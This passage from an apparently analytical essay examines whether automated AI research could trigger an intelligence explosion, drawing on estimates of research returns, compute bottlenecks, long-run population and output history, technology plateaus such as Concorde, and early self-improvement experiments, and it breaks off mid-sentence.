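Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

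| Software efficiency (start = 1) | Months, r = 1.2 | Months, r = 1 | Months, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 24 | 30 | 59 |
| 1,024 | 38 | 60 | 321 |
| about a million | 50 | 120 | 6,581 |
| infinite | 55 | never | never |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the model diverges after about 55 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and the twentieth ends after more than five centuries. Early data would again do little to distinguish the two cases, since the first two doublings take about a year in both.

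The parameter r determines whether growth diverges, and λ affects how soon. If r stays at 1.2 but λ is 0.5, the model diverges after 107 months instead of 55. Ord objects that models of this kind ignore the generation time, so neither figure is a forecast.

The step R = ZA is also somewhat questionable. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the cost of training a model, but the amount of research that AI can do depends on the cost of running one, and engineers could reduce one cost without reducing the other. If better software also makes each copy a better researcher, the feedback is stronger than the equation implies.

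### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the question in this form in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI has fully automated AI research and derive the conditions for an explosion. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, Jones's equation implies that r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Outsiders can try to observe both rates, so historical data can help to test the conditions even though people did the research.

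Neither growth rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of efficiency growth. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated threefold in 2024. For the whole training process, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. Among the inputs, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

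| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles every year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

These values run from well below the threshold to well above it. Cunningham and colleagues choose threefold growth for both efficiency and effort, so their r is 1, on the boundary between slowing progress and runaway progress. They admit this is rough. Staff numbers include people who do no research, there is little public data on the compute used for models since 2024, and outsiders don't know how the companies divide their spending.

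The method also depends on steady growth, which may already have ended. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently jumped, the older growth rates no longer describe it.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas instead related AI progress to research spending. According to Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But as with chips, a positive β does not show that r is below 1.

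### The compute bottleneck

Automated AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. In 2024, about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments rather than final training runs. If automation added a million researchers but no chips, most of them might have to wait for their experiments to run.

How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. More careful researchers might choose better experiments, stop bad ones early or learn more from each. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, since a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift its spending towards whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues judge the results inconclusive.

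Nobody knows whether useful experiments must get larger as the best models do. If tests on small models are enough, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments as software becomes more efficient. But if a test has to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve, the same chips can run only a few.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues point to a related problem. If algorithms have improved mainly for very large models, some improvements may be worth little without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of algorithms, A. With T fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10, after which capability stays at 100. With T at 100, capability could reach 10,000.

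This dependence may be weaker than past data suggest. AI companies expected to have much more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. Researchers whose compute had stopped growing would presumably look for algorithms that work well with the compute they already had, but past data provide little evidence about whether such algorithms exist.

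Thorstad's bottleneck argument also applies to the software itself. If training a model takes two steps that use equal resources and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole process is only 1.98 times more efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think such bursts of progress are likely, because improvements to a model's speed are much easier to check automatically than new architectures.

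Long training runs are a separate constraint, because adding researchers doesn't shorten a run that has already begun. A company can't use the full gain from more efficient software both to shorten training and to improve the model. Training an equally good model in less time shortens the loop, while training a better one in the same time increases the improvement from each cycle.

### More copies or better ones

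Jones's equation treats research effort as a single total, so it implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this odd consequence with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

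To avoid this, the paper divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. More capable software increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more efficient software lets the same chips do more work on those tasks. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

If AI work on a share α (alpha) of the tasks were free and unlimited, people could concentrate on the remaining tasks. Compared with the same people working without AI, research effort would be higher by a factor of

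(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The paper uses 0.61. At that value, automating half the tasks multiplies research effort by at most 6, and automating nine tenths of them by at most about 370. Extra copies of the AI cannot push it any higher. If tasks could not stand in for one another at all, so that σ was 0, automating nine tenths would yield a factor of ten, the same as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

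Greater capability alone also has a limited effect. Suppose the AI running on a company's chips supplies as much labour as its human staff. If the AI learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, research effort can at most double, because the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more tasks.

An explosion therefore needs two kinds of returns to exceed 1:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β, where η (eta) is the percentage rise in AI output per chip when A rises by 1%.
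- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β), where μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when A rises by 1%.

Surprisingly, AI never has to automate all of AI research. The human share can stay above zero forever, provided that it shrinks fast enough.

The paper estimates capability returns from METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The paper combines this trend with the lengths of tasks in METR's collection, assuming that the share of tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. It estimates efficiency returns from earlier measurements of algorithmic progress.

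The paper's central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of random draws from the paper's plausible ranges.

The largest source of uncertainty behind that 49% is the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else would remove 24%. The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments or training runs. If compute for experiments is a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high.

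Even the central estimate, r = 1.07, implies a fairly gradual explosion. In the simple model with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, software reaches infinity after more than 11 years. After five years, software would have doubled about 13 times, compared with ten times under steady exponential growth, and its level would be about eight times as high.

### How strong the loop is now

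All of these returns describe what happens in the long run, once AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of it. They multiply three numbers:

1. the returns to research, r;
2. the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
3. the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

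The loop is past its onset threshold if the product is above 1. Under full automation in the simple model, the last two numbers multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

Their measure of capability is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Each doubling of software efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop crosses the threshold if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

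The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56.

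Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Even if programmers work four times as fast, research speeds up by less, because it also needs compute. But the 9% gain per point is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added 19%, and the loop would already be past its threshold.

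The second number can also be estimated from spending. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 1% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one extra ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. The resulting estimate of the loop's strength depends heavily on the spending share, which companies don't publish.

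| Share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers | Loop strength if a point is worth 15% more copies | Loop strength if it is worth 30% more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

This table explains much of the disagreement between estimates. Models that assume full automation are close to the bottom row, where the loop is near or above the threshold even though r is only 1. Estimates of today's loop belong in the higher rows. If compute for experiments keeps taking half of all research spending, the loop stays below 1 in both columns unless r is higher than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

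The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the present loop. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which his claim amounts to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The top row gives a strength in that range for a spending share of 10%. Productivity surveys can produce a similar value. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a 1.4-fold gain over 16 points implies a strength of 0.14. Naam and the others may therefore agree about the equation and disagree mainly about how much current AI adds to research.

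A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, and the size of the speed-up can help to choose between these estimates. Suppose outside inputs, such as staff and chips, grow at a steady rate. Each gain in software then leads to a further gain, equal to the first multiplied by the loop's strength, which leads to another, and so on. Growth eventually becomes 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as it would be without the loop. That is 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast on Naam's figures and about 2.3 times at a strength of 0.56. METR later found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That finding fits the higher strength better, though it would still leave the loop below its threshold.

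Critics have objected that the ECI may not be the ideal measure of capability. The choice of scale matters for another of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, because a straight line on the ECI becomes an exponential curve if one defines capability as the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues do. But the choice does not affect the strength of the loop. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points on its scale, each point would add half as much to research and each efficiency gain would add twice as many points, so the two changes would cancel out.

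Naam's strongest evidence, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), is a comparison of internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolation for September 2026 implies that the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's own central estimate puts the real horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's puts it at about 9, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

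A gap this large is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as descriptions of real research. In the model of separate research tasks, however, capability returns depend on how fast the horizon grows, not on its length. If real horizons were 133 times shorter but doubled equally often, AI would have automated less of the work so far, but the returns would be the same. Naam's more important observation is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. The central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, so they would fall below their threshold only if the horizon grew less than about a third as fast as METR's trend.

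### Feedback through chips, data and money

A software loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself can still be part of a larger loop that is strong enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, covers this case by modeling technologies that help to improve one another.

A matrix records, for every pair of technologies, the percentage by which the yearly gain in the first rises when the level of the second rises by 1%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than 1. With only one technology, this eigenvalue is the growth exponent p.

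For example, suppose that 1% better software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.8%, and 1% better chips raise it by another 0.3%. Suppose also that the yearly gain in chips rises by 0.8% with 1% better chips and by 0.3% with 1% better software. Each technology on its own would have an exponent of 0.8, so its growth would slow down. But if both are 1% better, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and because this is above 1, the growth of the two together keeps accelerating. An r below 1 for software thus rules out an explosion in software alone, but not in the wider economy.

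Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to money. More capable AI earns more, and the earnings pay for chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop can run through a single company's revenue or through the whole economy, and its strength adds to that of the software loop. If the software loop is at 0.56, the others would have to contribute 0.44 to reach a total of 1. Nobody has measured them well enough to say whether they do. The calculation needs five more quantities, including how much economic output rises with AI capability.

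AI's contribution to the whole economy looks small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but their budgets come mostly from investors who expect future profits. Whether growth funded this way counts as self-enhancement depends on whether the system includes the investors.

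These wider loops also depend on construction, which is slow and which other people can stop. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The software loop could cross its threshold without strengthening the economic loops. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that customers pay for. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the software loop to speed up. AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising code and proving theorems while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. An acceleration inside AI companies would then need some time, or a further discovery, to reach the rest of the economy.

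## Long-run data on acceleration, levelling off and loss

A feedback loop that runs through a whole society may take centuries to become clear, so several researchers have looked for it in the history of population, output and technology. The most famous of their forecasts comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who calculated in *Doomsday* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

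They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, which makes N infinite. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, a close fit for data of this kind.

Population biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. In the growth equation used earlier, their fit corresponds to p = 2.01, almost exactly the exponent of 2 in Kremer's model. Each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the singular date.

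The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe and wanted to show that people would have to control their numbers. His paper does propose a control, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to a little over two children. But it also treats the formula as a good guide for at least three more generations, so it is fair to check the formula against the record.

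### When population left the curve

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. The table continues the comparison and adds percentage growth rates.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
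| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Yet Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, and Shendruk's comparison in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) also shows the formula holding until the 1990s. In the 1960s, population had grown faster than the formula predicted, and the formula took decades to catch up. Someone who checked only the size of the population would therefore have thought the forecast sound long after the growth rate had begun to fall.

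The number of people added per year kept rising until about 1990, when it exceeded 90 million. This inflection point came more than twenty years after the percentage growth rate began to fall. The earlier hyperbolic curve with a ceiling behaves the same way, unlike a plain logistic curve.

Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. The average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half by the late 2010s, while people in most countries became richer. According to one leading explanation, better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that better living conditions would keep raising population growth, but above a certain income, better conditions began to lower it.

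The fall continues. *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026) reports on a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that world fertility is now about 2.2 children per woman or lower. That is close to the level at which a generation only replaces itself, and to the level the peoplo-stat would have imposed. They expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the United Nations forecast of 2024 has a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

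### From population to output

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) took the population record back a million years. For the period since 10,000 BCE, he relied mainly on a historical atlas. For earlier dates, he used a few rough estimates based on how many people a given way of life could support. He compared the growth rate between successive estimates with the population at the start of each interval, rather than fitting one curve to the whole series. Up to 1960, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population. He assumed that income stayed near subsistence, so population could stand in for output. This assumption is reasonable for most of history but not for the last two centuries. Kremer changed the model so that people with high incomes have fewer children, and he did not forecast a singularity.

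If people now turn extra output into things other than children, total output may be a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) therefore studies gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

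Plagues, wars and lucky inventions also affect growth, and their effects carry into later centuries. Roodman's model therefore adds random shocks at every moment to the feedback from output to growth. After fitting the model, he used it to generate thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, so it looks like a typical product of the model.

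The fit gives a growth exponent p of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model makes infinite output almost certain, with a median date of 2047, though the date varies a good deal with the data. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make this outcome merely possible, and he doesn't believe that output will become infinite.

| Data used in Roodman's model | Median date of the singularity |
|---|---|
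| World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| The same, with the data ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| World output since 1 million BCE | 2041 or 2060, depending on how often the data sample recent decades |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

In the second row, adding nineteen years of data moved the forecast singularity sixteen years later, because output grew more slowly than the curve requires. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year.

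Roodman reports this weakness himself. When he fitted the model only to earlier data and used it to predict the next observation, output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low in every observation since 1990. Such runs would be rare if the shocks were independent. The industrial revolution and the steadiness of recent growth both seem to be more than random fluctuations around a fixed rule.

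He adds that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Textbook models produce a constant rate only because economists assume that something in them, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate. If output feeds back into every input, growth almost always either speeds up or dies away. This is a good reason not to treat the last two centuries as the natural state of an economy, but it doesn't show that growth will speed up next.

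Roodman also simulated a version in which production uses up natural resources that recover slowly. Output takes off even earlier than before, but then the resources collapse and output falls to zero. The same feedback can therefore lead to explosive growth or society-wide regression, depending on what it consumes. The simulation leaves out any human effort to conserve the resources, so it shows that such a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

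### One smooth acceleration or several jumps

These analyses assume that the ancient population estimates are reliable enough to fit. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Some early estimates also reflect theories of how populations grow, so they are weak evidence for similar theories.

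Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution but denies that this continued an older trend. Each type of society may instead have had its own typical growth rate, higher for farmers than for foragers and much higher for industrial societies, with a transition between each and the next. Farmers can accumulate draft animals and cleared land, which foragers on the move cannot, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. When Garfinkel tested Kremer's population data up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth. His range for the strength of the feedback corresponds to p between about 0.8 and 1.5.

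In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. No plausible estimate allows for that, so growth must have accelerated between the farming revolution and 1700. But nobody can rule out that the ancient figure is too low and that population only doubled by 1500. In that case, the same rate gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite possible, so growth need not have accelerated.

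Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, partly because a model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable parameters and so should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought such a model did not easily explain the data since 1500, which are the most reliable and show growth speeding up over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition spreading from country to country would produce the same pattern. Both points seem right, and together they mean that the only good data cover a single acceleration, which is not enough to show whether accelerations follow a rule.

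In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel's standard was too strict. He pointed out that the growth rate need not rise in proportion to output, as Kremer found it did, because any lasting positive response to output gives a finite-time singularity. This is mathematically correct, but Garfinkel's range includes the possibility that the growth rate does not respond to output at all.

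The dispute matters less for the next century than one might expect. The economist Robin Hanson described world output as a sequence of exponential stages, each much faster than the last, and suggested that output in the next stage might double within days. If such stages kept arriving at shorter intervals, they too would approach a singularity. Someone who believes in jumps can therefore expect another one, but can't predict its date from the curve, because a jump depends on a particular cause, such as farming or steam power, and the earlier data contain no information about when the next cause will appear.

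### Counting milestones

Another way to measure the pace of change is to list the great events of history and see how quickly they follow one another. Kurzweil did this to support his law of accelerating returns. His chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on two logarithmic scales. The points, from the first stars to the internet, fall close to a straight line.

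*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) analyses two lists of milestones, one of 27 from Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis and one of 20 from Alexander Panov. Earlier researchers found that, on both lists, the gap between each event and the next is about half the time remaining until a singular date, which they put at 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second.

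This pattern can appear even if history is not accelerating. If someone picks events from 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago, and so on, the gap after each event is half its age, so the points form a straight line and the singular date is the day the list is made. Someone using the same method in 1900 would have found a singularity in 1900. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, each event is on average 2.3 times closer to the present than the one before. People remember the recent past in more detail and care more about it, so they might well choose such a list even if important changes had come at a steady pace.

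How events are chosen, grouped and dated also matters. The Modis–Kurzweil list treats radio, electricity, cars and aviation as one milestone, although any of them could stand alone. It dates the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago, whereas Panov dates the discovery of fire to at least 600,000 years ago. Panov's last event, the collapse of the communist bloc, is not on the other list. Nobody has a unit of importance that could settle these choices.

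Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and got singularity dates of 2058 for the first, with an error of 18 years, and 2016, which had already passed, for the second. They attribute the difference partly to where each series ends, and conclude that an exact date is largely arbitrary. Their fit to world population data up to 2020 moved von Foerster's date to 2084. Even that curve implies an increase of about 120 million people in the following year, whereas the actual increase was about 75 million.

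They also argue that the singularity disappears if milestones are counted in discrete steps, as real events occur. Their step-by-step forecast puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the smooth curve's singular date of 2058. But this only moves the singularity to about 2103. Under their rule each gap is about a third shorter than the last, so the gaps of 30, 20 and 13 years and so on add up to less than 90 years, even though there are infinitely many of them. Discrete steps rule out a singularity if each takes some minimum time, as in Ord's theorem, but the steps in this forecast have no minimum.

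Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his own list. He fitted a logistic curve and found that the pace of change had about reached its maximum. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) summarises Modis's argument that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve, so future milestones will come increasingly far apart. We can't tell from a list that ends today whether he or Kurzweil is right, because the slowdown Modis expects would lie in the future. Fitted ceilings can also be unreliable. Modis cited American oil production as a case of logistic growth, but drillers later learned to extract oil from shale and raised output well above its 1970 peak.

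Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, try to make the choice of milestones less arbitrary by basing it on a theory. They divide the last 40,000 years into four systems of production, based on hunting, farming, industry and information, and divide each system into six phases. The rate at which the phases succeed one another fits a hyperbola almost perfectly, and the hyperbola's singularity falls early in the 22nd century.

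The excellent fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the theory gives the six phases roughly the same relative lengths in every system, which builds much of the regularity into the chronology. The current system is also unfinished, so the lengths of its later phases are inferred from the earlier ones rather than observed. The date is some eighty years later than the one from the other lists, which confirms how strongly the result depends on the choice of events.

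Grinin and colleagues interpret the singular date as a sign that the acceleration will have run out by then, not that an explosion will occur. They predict that progress will speed up from the 2030s, as ageing societies demand better medicine and more automation, and slow down towards the end of the century, when the same ageing makes societies less inventive.

In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire likewise treats the singular date as a rough marker of an inflection point, after which change continues at a slower pace. He compares this pattern with population growth and with the history of physics, where discoveries in each field followed an S-curve and the fields together formed a larger one. He places the fastest progress in physics in the early to middle 20th century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics.

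The population record supports LePoire on the direction of the change but not on its timing. Growth slowed before the singular date, as it had to. The percentage rate began to fall 58 years before that date, and the yearly gain about 37 years before. A hyperbola has no term for whatever will slow the growth, so it can't be used to predict how long before the singular date the slowdown will come.

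### Passenger aircraft

Levelling off is easier to study in a single technology, where the measure is not in dispute. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 300 km/h. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at about 900 km/h, and Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, at about 2,150 km/h. The cruising speed of the fastest airliners had therefore grown by about 5% a year for forty years. Had that growth continued, airliners would now fly at nearly the speed of a satellite in orbit.

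Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last commercial flight was in 2003. Passengers have since travelled at about the speed of the 707. Faster flight is physically possible but expensive, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. It also produced a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed many routes that might have been profitable.

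An analyst in 1976 would have had trouble predicting this from data on speed, because the last point on the curve was the highest and lay well above the trend of earlier jets. Data on costs and orders would have been more useful. The case also shows that a technology can level off on one measure while it improves on another. The fuel burned per passenger-kilometre by new airliners fell by nearly half between the late 1960s and the 2010s.

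Whether the end of Concorde was a regression depends on which system one means. Air travel lost a capability, since nobody can now buy a ticket to cross the Atlantic in three and a half hours. The wider society still has the theory, and air forces still fly faster than sound. In TRIZ terms, the product declined, but the knowledge behind it was hardly affected. An aircraft company that wanted a new Concorde would have to design it, test it and find customers, but it would not have to rediscover how supersonic flight works.

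### Tools in Tasmania

Knowledge can also disappear. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and many fish bones in the older layers of Tasmanian sites, but both had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they met perhaps 4,000 people with one of the simplest toolkits on record.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this loss in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) with a model of how people learn a skill. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than their model, typically by an amount α, but results vary with a spread β, so a few learners do better. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill then changes in each generation by

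−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners who can observe one another, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the distribution of the results. Skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577).

The threshold is 83 people for an easy skill with α/β = 5 and about 4,550 for a harder one with α/β = 9. A group of 4,000 would keep the easy skill and slowly lose the harder one, while a mainland population of many thousands in contact with one another would go on improving both. Isolation could therefore cause regression without any disaster or decline in intelligence. The combination model in which inventions go out of use has a similar threshold, but it depends on the number of inventions rather than the number of people.

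*Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, offers some support for the model. It compared the fishing tools of ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones.

Critics doubt both the model and its application to Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the toolkits of hunter-gatherers depend mainly on their environment and way of life. People at serious risk of going hungry need specialised equipment, but Tasmanians could live well without it. They may have stopped fishing because seals, shellfish and land animals provided more food for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that people in small societies often learn from their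 parents or other relatives rather than from the best practitioner, and that most studies of hunter-gatherers find no link between population and tools.

Archaeologists can't easily tell these explanations apart, because a forgotten skill and an abandoned one leave the same gap in the record. Henrich's model still shows that a society can become too small to maintain what it knows, but how often this has happened is much less certain. Population size also has a weak effect in the model, because skill depends on the logarithm of population size. Doubling the population adds the same small amount to each generation's progress, however large the population already is.

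### A loop that no longer runs through population

Kremer's loop between population and technology works only if higher output leads to more people, and it stopped doing so in the 1960s. Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, and suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers without waiting for children to be born and educated.

Growth since then fits a feedback loop with a missing link. Open Philanthropy reports that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Countries have kept this pace partly by moving a growing share of their people into research, which cannot continue forever. If ideas are also getting harder to find and population begins to shrink, Jones's equation implies that growth will eventually slow unless something else supplies the research effort.

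The long-run record makes it more plausible that a restored loop could speed up, since society-wide growth has accelerated at least once, but it is little help in estimating how fast this would happen. Neither Roodman's exponent of 1.55 nor the date of 2047 applies to a loop with different components. The exponent summarises a loop in which extra output took decades to produce another inventor. A company can put a new model to work in months, but it also needs chips and electricity, which ancient farmers did not.

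How the old loop broke may apply better to AI. Parents with more money decided to spend it differently, a decision the equation had no term for, while food was still sufficient and new ideas were still coming. A loop that runs through AI also depends on people choosing to spend the proceeds of one model on the next. If they stopped, capability might keep rising for some time, as population did after 1968, and the change would show first in the growth rate and in what companies were buying.

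## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves

Researchers can remove one feedback link from a small AI system and measure the effect, which is impossible with economic history. They let one copy of a program rewrite itself, stop another copy from changing the part that does the rewriting, and compare the results. Such experiments became common in 2026. Most of them show that AI systems can improve AI systems, but few test whether the systems also get better at making improvements.

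### Better agents and better improvers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that proposes, tests and keeps changes the "improver". A system can revise a single answer or make lasting changes to its model's parameters, scaffold or training tasks without changing the improver. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the improver. This is narrower than the usual sense, in which AI only has to help build more capable AI. Changing the improver does not necessarily make it better, and a fixed improver can still produce a long series of better agents.

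Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, set out what researchers must do to support each claim about such a system:

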